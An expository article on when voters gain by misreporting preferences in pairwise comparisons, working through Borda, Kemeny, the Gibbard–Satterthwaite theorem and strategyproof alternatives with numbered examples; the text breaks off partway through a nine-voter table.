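# Strategic misreporting in pairwise comparisons: when voters gain by lying and what it does to the final ranking

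## What are voters asked, and what counts as a lie?

A voter misreports strategically in a pairwise comparison when she is asked which of two options she prefers and names the one she likes less, because she expects the false answer to improve the group's decision from her point of view. The topic belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. In the basic setting, a voting centre chooses which pairwise queries to put to the voters. Each query asks one voter which of two named options she prefers. The centre records the answers and uses an aggregation rule to turn them into a winner or a ranking.

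### Why ask about two options at a time

Ideally, every member of a hiring committee would rank all the applicants, but as Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Lie on the Fly*, members have little time and may be reluctant to write out and disclose a complete list. Students who grade each other's work in large online courses face a similar difficulty because they have no training in grading. In *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading*, Raman and Joachims (2014) therefore prefer to ask students which piece of work is better and calculate the marks with a statistical procedure.

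Experiments give this preference decent support. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 100 subjects in each. Subjects were randomly assigned either to estimate numbers directly or to pick the larger of two. The researchers then converted the estimates into comparisons so that they could count errors the same way for both groups. Comparing produced fewer errors in all seven tasks. For the areas of circles, the error rate was 6% with direct comparisons and 18% with converted estimates; for distances between cities, the rates were 17% and 46%. The gap was much smaller for advertising taglines (29% against 31%), where "error" could only mean disagreement among subjects, since no tagline is objectively the best. Comparing was also faster in every task,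 presumably in part because one choice covers two items.

Comparisons also avoid differences in how people use rating scales. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, one annotator gave the extreme scores of 1 or 5 in 10% of cases and another in 81%. The annotators' rank correlations with the group consensus were modestly higher when they compared pairs (0.78 to 0.92) than when they scored items singly (0.71 to 0.87).

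Each pairwise comparison gives only one bit of information, whereas a score between 0 and 100 can take about a hundred values. The number of possible pairs also grows with the square of the number of options, from 45 pairs for ten applicants to 4,950 for a hundred. Goldberger and Rudi (2026) note in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* that a centre with no prior information will waste many early queries, for instance by comparing the two worst applicants. They recommend starting with low-effort thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and using comparisons once the serious contenders are clear.

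### Rankings and what the centre can infer

The centre rarely has to ask about every pair, because it assumes that each voter has a ranking in mind. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) gives the standard definition of a ranking as a relation between options that is complete, asymmetric and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the voter prefers one to the other. Asymmetry means that if she prefers a to b, she does not also prefer b to a. Transitivity means that if she prefers a to b and b to c, she also prefers a to c. A preference for a over b is usually written a≻b, and a≻b≻c≻d is a ranking of four options.

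Transitivity lets the centre infer answers to questions it hasn't asked. Four options form six pairs, but a voter who has said a≻b, b≻c and c≻d has settled all six. In the procedure that Naamani-Dery and colleagues study, the centre never asks a question whose answer it can already infer, and it notices at once if a voter contradicts herself. The same inference multiplies the effect of a false answer. Suppose a voter whose true ranking is a≻b≻c≻d has honestly said a≻b and then falsely says d≻a. The centre infers that she also prefers d to b, so her one lie adds two false preferences to the record.

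Conitzer (2014) observes in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* that finding a voter's full ranking by comparisons is the same problem as sorting a list. For m options, this takes on the order of m log m queries. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and each answer is guaranteed to eliminate at most half of those remaining. In the worst case, any method therefore needs at least 22 queries, and a standard sorting method needs 25.

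A centre that needs only the winner can often stop sooner. Lu and Boutilier, in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*, tested a method that picks each query for its likely effect on the outcome. On 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, it identified the winner under the Borda rule (defined below) after an average of 11.82 queries per voter. On 3,662 ballots from an Irish election with twelve candidates, it needed 18.57, while sorting would have taken 33.

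Savings of this size are not guaranteed. Conitzer notes that under Borda and several other common rules, the centre must collect nearly all of the voters' preference information for some electorates. Structure in the preferences helps a great deal. Preferences are "single-peaked" if the options lie on a line, like possible budgets, and each voter likes options less the further they lie from her favourite in either direction. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) describes how to recover a voter's single-peaked ranking with only m − 1 queries. The centre asks her to compare the two options at the ends of the line, ranks the loser last, and repeats with the remaining options. All of these counts assume that voters answer honestly.

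### From answers to a result

The most direct way to combine the answers is pairwise majority. For each pair of options, the centre counts how many voters prefer each one, and the option with more support wins. An option that beats every other option is the Condorcet winner.

Transitivity holds for each voter but can fail for the group. *Connecting Arrow's Theorem, voting theory, and the traveling salesperson problem* (Saari, 2022) gives an example with 70 voters, of whom 25 hold x≻y≻z, 23 hold y≻z≻x and 22 hold z≻x≻y. A majority of 47 to 23 prefers x to y, and 48 to 22 prefer y to z, but 45 to 25 prefer z to x, so every option loses to another. A centre that inferred from the first two results that the group prefers x to z would be wrong, so it can apply transitivity only within one voter's answers.

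The Borda rule always gives each option a score, which is the number of pairwise comparisons it wins, summed over all voters. With m options, a voter's favourite gets m − 1 points from her, her second choice m − 2, and her last choice none. (Some authors, including Naamani-Dery and colleagues, add one point to each of these values, which changes no result.) In the 70-voter example, x wins 47 comparisons against y and 25 against z, for a score of 72. Since y scores 71 and z scores 67, the Borda ranking is x≻y≻z.

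The Kemeny distance between two rankings is the number of pairs that they order differently, so a≻b≻c and b≻a≻c are at distance 1, while a≻b≻c and its reverse are at distance 3. The Kemeny rule outputs the ranking with the smallest total distance to the voters' rankings. For the 70 voters, x≻y≻z has a total distance of 90 and the runner-up, y≻z≻x, has 94. Kemeny thus agrees with Borda here, by overriding the narrowest of the three majorities.

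The rules can also disagree when everyone is honest. If a Condorcet winner exists, the Kemeny rule always places it first, but the Borda rule may not, as *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (2010) illustrates with five votes. For a simple example, suppose three voters have a≻b≻c and two have b≻c≻a. Three of the five prefer a to each rival, but the Borda scores are 6 for a and 7 for b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* traces the dispute over which should win to the eighteenth century and the two founders of voting theory, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet. The dispute remains unsettled. Saari argues that the Borda ranking reflects the voters' preferences most accurately because it removes the circular part of the majorities.

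### Misreports, errors, ties and bribes

A misreport is an answer that differs from the voter's true preference and that she gives to improve the result for herself. Much of the literature calls this "manipulation". Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, use the word as a technical term and concede that such voting may not be manipulative in the everyday sense. Endriss (2011) explains in the lecture slides *Strategic Manipulation* that once lying is possible, theory has to distinguish the ballot a voter reports from the preference she actually has, and that she is truthful when the two coincide. The aggregation rules did not need this distinction, and the centre sees only the reported ballot.

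For that reason a misreport can look exactly like an error. A student who misjudges two essays and a student who knowingly marks down a rival may send the same answer. Over many answers, independent errors tend to cancel out, while misreports push the result in the direction the voter wants. Evidence that a method tolerates errors is therefore weak evidence that it tolerates lies. In *Aggregating partial rankings with applications to peer grading* (Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris, 2014), for example, each student ranks only a few assignments and a Borda-like rule merges the rankings. The method held up very well in experiments with imperfect graders, but graders who sabotage competitors are a separate problem.

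Most of the theory excludes indifference. Conitzer and Lederer both assume that a voter always prefers one of any two options. Real voters sometimes have no preference, and if the centre forces them to choose, neither answer is a lie. When the annotators in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* could declare a tie, some never did and one did in 25.7% of comparisons. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. The paper interprets this as a sign that excessive ties hide real differences in quality. A voter who has a preference could also declare a tie strategically, and that would count as a misreport.

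Finally, a misreport comes from a voter acting on her own preferences. Paying voters to change their answers is bribery, and adding or removing candidates or voters, or redrawing districts, is what the literature calls control. Endriss treats both as distinct from misreporting. They matter in practice but need different remedies, since an organiser can rig the list of options even when every voter is honest.

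Conitzer and Walsh list several reasons to worry about voters misreporting, though they acknowledge that some scholars see no cause for concern. A widely liked option may lose merely because everyone expects it to lose, and afterwards nobody can tell from the votes how popular it was. Well-informed voters gain influence over the less informed. Voters also spend effort working out how to vote that they could have spent on something else.

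The cleanest remedy would be a strategyproof rule, under which no voter can ever get a result she prefers by misreporting. Formally, let R be the list of all voters' true rankings, and let R′ be a list that differs from R only in the ranking of one voter, i. A rule F that selects a winner is strategyproof if there is no choice of R, i and R′ for which voter i truly prefers F(R′) to F(R). A single profitable lie in one possible electorate is enough to fail this test, and an impossibility theorem shows that hardly any rule passes when there are three or more options.

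### A lie that works under one rule and fails under another

A committee of three is hiring one of four applicants, a, b, c and d. Voters 1 and 2 have the true preferences a≻b≻c≻d, and voter 3 has b≻a≻c≻d. If all three answer honestly, a receives 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 Borda points, b receives 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, c receives 3 and d receives none, so a gets the job.

Now suppose voter 3 falsely says that she prefers c to a and d to a, and answers the other four queries honestly. Her reported ranking becomes b≻c≻d≻a. Applicant a loses two points, and c and d gain one each.

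| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score, honest answers | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Borda score, after voter 3's misreport | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Voters who rank a above this option, honest answers | – | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Voters who rank a above this option, after the misreport | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under Borda, b now wins by 7 to 6. Voter 3 had already placed b first, so she helped b by pretending to prefer two other applicants to b's only serious rival. This lowered the rival's score, and the two applicants were too far behind to win as a result. This one case shows that the Borda rule is not strategyproof.

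She needs both lies to win outright. If she had lied only about c, a and b would have tied at 7. She cannot lie only about d, because d≻a would form a cycle with her honest answers a≻c and c≻d, and the centre would recognise the contradiction.

Under pairwise majority, the same two lies do not change the outcome. Applicant a still beats b by 2 to 1, and its victories over c and d shrink only from 3–0 to 2–1, so a is still the Condorcet winner. The Kemeny ranking is also still a≻b≻c≻d. Its total distance rises from 1 to 3, while that of b≻a≻c≻d rises from 2 to 4. The lies fail because the contest that matters to voter 3 is a against b, where she already votes for b, and her answers about c and d do not affect it. This example does not show that majority-based rules are strategyproof in general, because voters 1 and 2 agree on every pair and voter 3 could not outvote them whatever she answered.

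The centre cannot detect the lie from the answers it holds, because an honest voter with the ranking b≻c≻d≻a would have given the same ones. Voter 3 does, however, need to know roughly what the others will say. If voters 1 and 2 had held a≻c≻b≻d, her two lies would have left a and c tied at 6 points and b on 5, and a tie-break could have given the job to c, whom she likes less than a. What a voter can learn about the others matters especially when the centre asks its queries one at a time.

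### What the voter wants from the result

So far voter 3 has cared only about who gets the job. Often, though, the group needs a whole ranking. One reason, which Conitzer notes, is that some options may later turn out not to be feasible. The first-choice applicant may decline, for example. When the output is a whole ranking, it is harder to say which result a voter prefers. Lederer remarks that it is unclear in general whether a voter whose true ranking is a≻b≻c would prefer the output b≻a≻c or c≻a≻b. The usual solution is to assume that she wants the output to be as close as possible to her own ranking in Kemeny distance, so she prefers b≻a≻c, at distance 1, to c≻a≻b, at distance 2.

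Lederer defends the assumption by arguing that many applications already choose the ranking with the smallest total Kemeny distance, which makes sense only if voters like rankings that resemble their own. He also accepts that a different measure of distance may lead to different results. Kemeny distance gives a swap at the bottom of the list the same weight as a swap at the top, so the assumption fits some voters less well than others. A committee member with one position to fill, for example, would probably care more about the top.

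In the three-voter example, voter 3's misreport serves both goals. It changes the Borda ranking from a≻b≻c≻d to b≻a≻c≻d, which puts her favourite first and matches her true ranking exactly. But the two goals can easily conflict. Suppose a voter's true ranking is a≻b≻c≻d. If she cares only about the winner, she will prefer the output a≻d≻c≻b to b≻a≻c≻d because a comes first. If she cares about closeness, she will prefer b≻a≻c≻d, which differs from her own ranking in one pair, while a≻d≻c≻b differs in three.

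## When is an honest answer always best?

With two options and majority rule, no voter can gain by lying. Suppose a voter prefers a to b and the number of voters is odd. If the others already give one option a lead of two or more, that option wins whatever she answers. If the others divide evenly, her answer decides the winner, so she gets a only by answering honestly. Honesty is therefore sometimes better for her and never worse, and she doesn't need to know anything about the other voters to see this. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy.

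The same argument applies to any rule for choosing between two options in which a vote for an option can never hurt it. For example, if a club changes its constitution only when two thirds of its members agree, no member can gain by voting dishonestly. Lying could help only under a rule where a vote can hurt the option it is for, such as one that elects the option with fewer votes.

### Deciding each pair separately

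In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List work out how far this safety extends when groups must answer yes or no to several logically connected propositions. Ranking is one such case, since "a is preferable to b" is a proposition and transitivity connects it to others. They call a rule manipulable if some voter who disagrees with the group's answer to a proposition could reverse it by reporting a false judgment, perhaps about a different proposition.

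Their central theorem is that, when voters may hold any consistent set of judgments, a rule is free of manipulation exactly when it is independent and monotonic. Independence means that the group's answer to a proposition depends only on the voters' answers to that proposition. Monotonicity means that extra support for a proposition never causes the group to reject it.

These conditions are sufficient because, under an independent rule, a voter can affect the result for a and b only through her answer about that pair, and monotonicity ensures that a false answer cannot help her. The conditions are also necessary. If monotonicity fails, extra support sometimes hurts, and a supporter can gain by withholding hers. If independence fails, two sets of reports can contain the same answers about a and b but lead to different results for that pair. If we change the first set into the second one voter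 at a time, at some point a voter reverses the result for a and b by altering only her answers about other pairs. One of the two results contradicts her own view of a and b, so she gains by lying when her honest answers would produce that result.

A separate majority vote on every pair satisfies both conditions. A voter may still have a reason to lie, however, if she doesn't want the group to share her judgment. Dietrich and List give the example of an oil company's owner who believes that carbon emissions warm the planet but doesn't want the group to conclude this, because that would raise his taxes. They prove that freedom from manipulation amounts to strategyproofness if each voter wants the group's answers to match her own.

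### How a cycle connects the pairs

Majorities on separate pairs can form a cycle, as they did for the 70 voters in the earlier example. A centre that needs a ranking must then override at least one majority, and the sizes of all the majorities determine which one. Voters can therefore sometimes gain by lying. Suppose that, of nine voters, three hold a≻b≻c, four hold b≻a≻c and two hold c≻a≻b. If everyone is honest, a beats both rivals and the Kemeny ranking is a≻b≻c. The four b-supporters can't improve b's result against a, because they already vote for b over a. Now suppose they all falsely say that they prefer c to a.

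| | Honest answers | After the misreport |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 5–4 | 5–4 |
| b against c | 7–2 | 7–2 |
| a against c | 7–2 | 3–6 |
| Answers that agree with a≻b≻c | 19 | 15 |
| Answers that agree with b≻c≻a | 13 | 17 |

Now a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that agrees with the most answers, or equivalently the one with the smallest total distance. That ranking is now b≻c≻a, which agrees with 17 of the 27 answers. The centre has overridden the 5–4 majority for a over b, although nobody changed an answer about a and b. By Dietrich and List's theorem, a lie can work only if independence fails in this way.

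The same thing can happen without any ranking. In another of their examples, a university grants tenure only to candidates who are good at both teaching and research. One committee member thinks the candidate is good at both, one thinks only the teaching is good, and one thinks only the research is. Separate votes approve the teaching and the research by 2 to 1 each, so the candidate gets tenure even though two of the three members oppose it. The member who doubts the teaching can block tenure by falsely voting against the research. A single vote on tenure would remove the temptation to lie, but the committee would have no agreed reasons for its decision.

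Dietrich and List show that this conflict has no good solution for rankings. Suppose that the group's answers must always form a complete and consistent ranking, and that every pair can come out either way. Then only a dictatorship, which copies one fixed voter's answers, is free of manipulation. (A weaker standard, which looks at the distance between whole rankings, needs separate treatment.)

The group can avoid this problem by leaving some pairs undecided. With three options and nine voters, the centre could accept a pairwise result only if at least seven voters support it. Accepted results then cannot form a cycle, because a cycle would need at least 21 supporting answers. Each voter can agree with at most two of its three steps, so nine voters can give at most 18. The b-supporters' lie now achieves nothing for b. But even when everyone is honest, the group concludes only that a and b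 are both better than c, so a hiring committee would still not know whom to hire.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Lying can still help a voter when a rule names only a winner, even though a voter who cares only about the winner has fewer results to influence. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in a 1975 paper, independently proved that the only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. Their theorem covers rules that always name exactly one winner, leave nothing to chance and allow voters to have any ranking. There must be at least three options, each of which wins for some combination of ballots.

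A dictatorship is trivially strategyproof because the dictator already gets her favourite and nobody else has any influence. The condition that every option can win is also essential. Without it, a centre could discard all but two options in advance and hold a majority vote between those two. Nobody would gain by lying, but the other options could not win however popular they were.

Gibbard derived the theorem from a more general result about "game forms", which are games without values attached to the outcomes. Players' moves in a game form need not be rankings, so a series of pairwise queries is also a game form. A centre therefore cannot avoid the theorem merely by replacing ranked ballots with queries.

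Strategyproofness concerns lies by one voter at a time. The four b-supporters lied together, but their example also contains a profitable lie by a single voter. If only two of them lie, a still wins. If three lie, a≻b≻c and b≻c≻a tie with 16 answers each, and the fourth lie makes b win. So if three of the four truly hold b≻c≻a and ties go to the alphabetically earlier ranking, the remaining b-supporter can change the winner from a to b by lying alone.

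Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) propose measuring such a gain by the number of extra honest copies of the voter's ballot that would achieve the same result. Here b needs two extra ballots of b≻a≻c to win honestly, because with only one, a still wins on the tie-break.

The theorem's proof also begins by changing ballots one at a time. The version Endriss presents relies on strong monotonicity. Under a strongly monotonic rule, if x wins and some voters then change their rankings without moving x below any option it was previously above, x must still win.

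Every strategyproof rule has this property. Suppose a rule lacks it. Then for some change of this kind, if voters switch from their old rankings to their new ones one at a time, some voter is the first whose switch makes another option, y, win instead of x. If her new ranking has x above y, a voter who truly held the new ranking would gain by reporting the old one. If her new ranking has y above x, so did her old one, because x has not fallen below anything. A voter who truly held the old ranking would then gain by reporting the new one. So the rule is not strategyproof.

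The remaining step is Muller and Satterthwaite's theorem that strong monotonicity implies dictatorship when there are three or more options and each can win. The proof also uses a cycle. A group of voters is decisive for x over y if y can never win when everyone in the group prefers x to y. Strong monotonicity makes the whole electorate decisive for every pair. Suppose we split any group that is decisive for x over y into two parts. One part ranks the options x≻y≻z, the other z≻x≻y, and everyone outside the group y≻z≻x, with any further options at the bottom. These rankings form the same cycle as those of the 70 voters.

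Since the group is decisive, y cannot win. Only the voters in the first part prefer x to z, so if x wins, strong monotonicity makes that part decisive for x over z. If z wins, the other part is decisive for z over y by the same reasoning. Either way, a smaller group is decisive for some pair. Repeating the division eventually leaves one voter, and a similar argument extends her power to all pairs, which makes her a dictator.

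The theorem guarantees that there is at least one electorate in which a voter can gain by lying, but such electorates could be common or rare.

### Options on a line

The theorem assumes that voters may have any ranking. If their preferences are single-peaked along a known line of options, a simple rule is strategyproof. With an odd number of voters, the centre asks for each voter's favourite, puts these favourites in order along the line and elects the middle one. Endriss proves this by considering a voter whose favourite is to the right of the winner. If she names the winner or a different option to its right, the winner stays the same. If she names an option to the left, the winner can only move left, further from her favourite.

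The winner under this median rule is also the Condorcet winner. More than half of the voters have their favourites at the winner or to its right, and all of them prefer the winner to any option on its left. The same argument works for options on its right. Conitzer notes that pairwise majorities never form a cycle in this setting, so with an odd number of voters the centre can use them directly as the group's ranking. In every contest, a voter's honest answer supports the option she prefers, and no contest affects another. If the centre asks its queries one after another, honesty remains best for each voter as long as the others are honest too.

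The nine voters' true preferences are single-peaked on the line b–a–c. Four voters have their favourite at b, three at a and two at c. Counting from the b end, the fifth of the nine favourites is a, so a wins. If a b-supporter pretends that her favourite is c, she can only help move the winner from a to c, which she likes least.

Yet a group among the same nine voters could gain by lying under the Kemeny rule, because the rule accepts the ballot b≻c≻a. That ballot puts the middle option last, so nobody with single-peaked preferences on this line could honestly cast it. In *Manipulation and Single‐Peakedness*, Penn, Patty and Gailmard (2011) prove more generally that if a procedure does not use a line fixed in advance, only a dictatorship can prevent profitable lies by both individuals and groups, even when everyone's preferences are single-peaked on some line. The centre therefore has to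 know the line and enforce it. In the example, it would reject any voter who reports both b≻a and c≻a.

Conitzer and Walsh point out that a centre cannot make preferences single-peaked when they are not. If it refuses ballots that do not fit, it forces honest voters with unusual preferences to misreport. Budgets and tax rates often fit on a line, but job applicants usually don't because they differ in several ways at once. Even political candidates may not fit, since voters may also care about how likeable they are, as Conitzer mentions. Dietrich and List cite the hypothesis that discussion leads people to see an issue along a single dimension, which would make single-peakedness a more realistic assumption for groups that deliberate before voting.

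Endriss cites a weaker condition, due to Amartya Sen, that also guarantees a Condorcet winner and removes the gain from lying. It requires every set of three options to include one that no voter ranks last (or one that none ranks first, or one that none ranks in the middle). Hervé Moulin showed that the centre can also change the rule by adding fixed imaginary voters, or "phantom peaks", before it takes the median. This could, for example, favour the status quo without giving anyone a reason to lie.

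### Leaving part of the decision to chance

The theorem also does not cover rules that use a lottery. Extending strategyproofness to these rules requires knowing how voters compare lotteries, which a ranking does not show. A voter with a≻b≻c might prefer b for certain to an even chance of a or c, or the other way round. If she values the options at 3, 2 and 0, she prefers b, because the lottery is worth 1.5 on average. If she values b at 1 instead, she prefers the lottery. The usual definition therefore requires honesty to maximise her expected value for every set of values that fits her ranking.

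Gibbard (1977) showed in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that every strategyproof rule is a lottery over two simple types of rule: unilateral rules, in which at most one voter can affect the outcome, and duple rules, in which at most two options can win. Conitzer and Walsh consider the result mostly discouraging, since the lottery discards either all the ballots but one or all the options but two, though they call some of the strategyproof rules "perhaps not entirely unreasonable".

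One such rule draws a voter at random and elects her favourite. With the nine voters, b wins with probability 4/9, a with 3/9 and c with 2/9, so the Condorcet winner is less likely to win than b. However, the rule never elects an option when every voter prefers some other option to it. According to Conitzer and Walsh, no other strategyproof rule guarantees this when there are three or more options.

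Another rule draws a pair of options at random and picks the majority winner. Here a wins if it is drawn with b or c, so its chance is 2/3, while b wins only against c and has a chance of 1/3. If the four b-supporters falsely say that they prefer c to a, c beats a, and all three options have a chance of 1/3. The lie moves a probability of 1/3 from a to c, the option the liars like least, and b gains nothing. Lying doesn't help because each possible contest is a two-option majority vote, in which honesty is a dominant strategy. If the centre makes the draw first, it needs only one query per voter.

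But the draw often misses the best option. With m options, the Condorcet winner is in m − 1 of the m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs, so it wins with probability 2/m. That is one chance in five with ten applicants, and one in fifty with a hundred. The draw may also produce the two worst applicants, one of whom then gets the job. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) proves that this is the only strategyproof rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike and guarantees a Condorcet winner a chance of at least 2/m. So no such rule can guarantee more. Lederer's *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* describes the rules that Gibbard's theorem permits as either indecisive or unfair.

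Some rules avoid both theorems by returning a set of tied winners, and a few of these are strategyproof under certain assumptions about how voters compare sets. But a committee filling one job must choose one person. Conitzer and Walsh note that once the organiser specifies how to choose from the set, by a fixed order or by lot, one of Gibbard's results applies again.

### Does it matter if voters lie?

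Dowding and van Hees (2006), in *In Praise of Manipulation*, argue that supporters of democracy should not worry about voters misreporting their preferences. They answer the charge that strategic voters are dishonest by distinguishing sincere from insincere manipulation. In the American presidential election of 2000, some supporters of Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore because Nader had no real chance and they wanted to stop George W. Bush. Dowding and van Hees see nothing insincere in voting for the best outcome one can get, just as a person who buys beer because she can't afford champagne is not lying about her tastes. They prove that under plurality rule, where the option with the most first places wins, any group that can gain by misreporting can do so in this sincere way.

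This defence does not cover the lies that matter most in pairwise comparisons. Dowding and van Hees define a sincere manipulator as a voter who moves the option she hopes to elect to the top of her ballot and changes nothing else. The b-supporters already had b at the top. They succeeded by claiming to prefer c, their last choice, to a, and voter 3 in the hiring example did much the same under the Borda rule. *The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform*, a master's thesis by Laiho (2026) that reviews the debate, reports another defence from Gschwend and Meffert. They argue that a tactical vote is not really a lie, because an ordinary ballot asks people whom they want to vote for, not whom they most prefer. This defence also works less well here, because a pairwise query does ask which option the voter prefers.

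Dowding and van Hees also answer practical objections to strategic voting that Satterthwaite raised in his doctoral thesis. He argued that it favours skilled voters, wastes effort, encourages people to hide their preferences, makes politicians' voting records hard to interpret and adds randomness to the outcome. They reply mainly that most of these problems come from unequal information. In their view, the possibility of voting strategically is even useful, since it gives people a reason to learn how their voting system works and what their fellow citizens want. They add that strategyproof rules do not end deception. In a close two-candidate race, one side can still pretend that the other is safely ahead, hoping that the other side's supporters will stay at home.

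They concede that randomness is perhaps the strongest objection, and the nine-voter example shows why. Suppose the three a-supporters expect the b-supporters' lie and retaliate by falsely saying that they prefer c to b. Now c beats a by 6 to 3 and b by 5 to 4, so c wins, although seven of the nine voters like it least. The a-supporters have miscalculated, because once the b-supporters lie, no answer the a-supporters give can save a. The two c-supporters could have saved a by falsely ranking it above c. This fits what MacIntyre (2002) claims in *|n| cheers for democracy*, that strategic voting need never harm a majority. But the majority that prefers a to b can protect itself here only if some of its members learn of the plan in time and lie too.

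Conitzer and Walsh raise their worry about less informed voters partly in response to Dowding and van Hees. Laiho adds that a greater incentive to learn only shifts the inequality to time and money, because people with more of them can learn more. He cites Eggers and Vivyan, who found that richer and older voters tend to be better at voting strategically. This seems a fair reply, since equal access to information would weaken the objection, but the possibility of manipulation does not provide it.

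Studies disagree on whether strategic voting makes outcomes worse. In *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*, Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka (2022) simulated rules that, like Borda, award points by position. They found that a manipulator usually lowers social welfare, and that the best rule for honest voters is usually not the best when a manipulator is present. Aki Lehtinen found in other simulations, cited by Laiho and by Dowding and van Hees, that strategic voting can raise average welfare. His explanation is that it lets voters with strong preferences express them even when the ballot records only an order.

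*Bayesian Vote Manipulation* (2012) gives a reason to expect that lying does limited damage. If a rule picks the option with the highest welfare score, any option with a reasonable chance of winning must already score close to the top, so the group loses little if a lie makes that option win. When the nine voters are honest, the Borda scores are 12 for a, 11 for b and 4 for c. Measured by these scores, the group loses one point from the b-supporters' successful lie. The argument does not cover a miscalculation like the a-supporters', which loses the group eight points.

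Dowding and van Hees limit their case to democratic decisions, where learning about one's fellow citizens is valuable in itself. That benefit is much smaller when students compare essays or a committee compares applicants. In those settings, the centre often wants the answers themselves as evidence of quality, and a false answer damages that evidence even if the winner stays the same.

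## Can a voter pull the whole ranking towards her own?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns rules that choose only a winner. A rule that produces a whole ranking has many more possible results, 24 with four options and 120 with five, and we can't tell whether a voter gained by lying without assuming something about how voters compare those rankings. Voters are usually assumed to judge them by Kemeny distance from their own true ranking. A rule is then Kemeny-strategyproof if no voter can ever bring the result closer to her true ranking by misreporting.

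Whether a lie counts as successful depends on this assumption. In the nine-voter example, the four b-supporters changed the winner from a to b by lying. But the honest result, a≻b≻c, and the new one, b≻c≻a, each differ from their true ranking in one pair, so they gained nothing by Kemeny distance.

Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff*, adopt the assumption but report an objection from Nishimura and Ok. A professor ranks three job candidates a≻b≻c. His department will hire the highest available candidate in its joint ranking, but does not yet know who will be available. The joint rankings b≻a≻c and a≻c≻b each differ from his in one pair, so by Kemeny distance he should be indifferent between them. But a≻c≻b gives him a better result if all three candidates are available, or only a and b, while b≻a≻c is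 better for him only if just b and c are available. He would probably prefer a≻c≻b. The objection carries some weight, since uncertainty about who will accept is a main reason for wanting a whole ranking.

### A weaker test

Bossert and Sprumont (2014), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation*, assume much less about what voters want. One ranking lies between two others if it agrees with both of them on every pair where those two agree. For example, a≻b≻c≻d lies between a≻d≻c≻b and b≻c≻a≻d, which agree only that a is above d. A rule is betweenness-strategyproof if no voter can misreport and get a different output that lies between the honest output and her own ranking. Such an output would agree with her on more pairs without losing any existing agreement, which would reduce its Kemeny distance from her ranking. Every Kemeny-strategyproof rule is therefore also betweenness-strategyproof.

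The Kemeny rule is betweenness-strategyproof with any number of options. Suppose a voter wants to replace the honest output with a ranking between it and her own. On every pair where that ranking differs from the honest output, her honest answer already supports the ranking she wants. Lying cannot increase its support relative to the honest output, so if it loses when she is honest, it also loses when she lies.

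The Borda rule fails even this test. Voter 3 on the hiring committee changed the Borda ranking from a≻b≻c≻d to b≻a≻c≻d, which was her own ranking.

But the betweenness test also excludes some lies that seem to benefit the voter. Athanasoglou (2016), in *Strategyproof and efficient preference aggregation with Kemeny-based criteria*, describes seven voters who rank six options under the Kemeny rule. One voter's true ranking is b≻f≻d≻e≻c≻a. When everyone is honest, the output is c≻f≻b≻d≻a≻e, which contradicts her on six of the fifteen pairs and puts her second-to-last option first. By misreporting, she can obtain f≻b≻d≻a≻e≻c, which contradicts her on only three. Betweenness does not count this as a gain, because the new output is not between her true ranking and the honest output. Both of those place c above a, while the new output places a above c. That is the only pair she loses, and she gains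 four others.

### Safe with three options, not with four

With three options, the Kemeny rule also passes the stricter test, at least when the number of voters is odd. If a lie brings the output closer to the voter's ranking, the new output must either fall between her ranking and the honest output or be the exact reverse of the honest output. Athanasoglou proves that a voter can gain from such a reversal only if the voters divide exactly evenly on every pair, either before or after her lie. That cannot happen with an odd number of voters, and with an even number a suitable tie-break removes the problem. Athanasoglou also shows that groups can still gain by lying together.

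Once there are four options, a voter can pull the whole ranking towards her own by lying. In another of Athanasoglou's examples, five voters hold d≻c≻b≻a, d≻a≻c≻b, b≻d≻a≻c, c≻b≻d≻a and a≻b≻c≻d. The honest Kemeny ranking is b≻d≻a≻c, at distance 3 from the first voter's own. If she lies on one comparison and says she prefers c to d, c moves from last place to first and the output becomes c≻b≻d≻a, at distance 2 from her true ranking.

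For years nobody knew whether some other rule could do better. Bossert and Storcken, who introduced the Kemeny-distance approach in 1992, had ruled out only rules that resist lies by groups and meet a technical independence condition. Athanasoglou and colleagues then found the first non-trivial rules that are Kemeny-strategyproof for any number of voters and options. They call these "semi-dictator" rules because one voter has far more influence than the others but does not decide everything. It was still unknown whether a rule could be Kemeny-strategyproof and treat all voters alike.

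### One false answer among nine voters

Lederer proves two impossibility theorems. The first is that no majority-consistent rule is Kemeny-strategyproof when there are four or more options and enough voters. A majority-consistent rule, such as the Kemeny rule, must output the ranking formed by the pairwise majorities whenever they form one.

The proof uses nine voters, whose true rankings are:

| Voter | Ranking | Voter | Ranking | Voter | Ranking |
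|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c≻d≻b≻a | 4 | c≻b≻a≻d | 7 | d≻c≻b≻a |
| 2 | b≻a≻d≻c | 5 | a≻d≻c≻b | 8 | d≻a≻b≻c |
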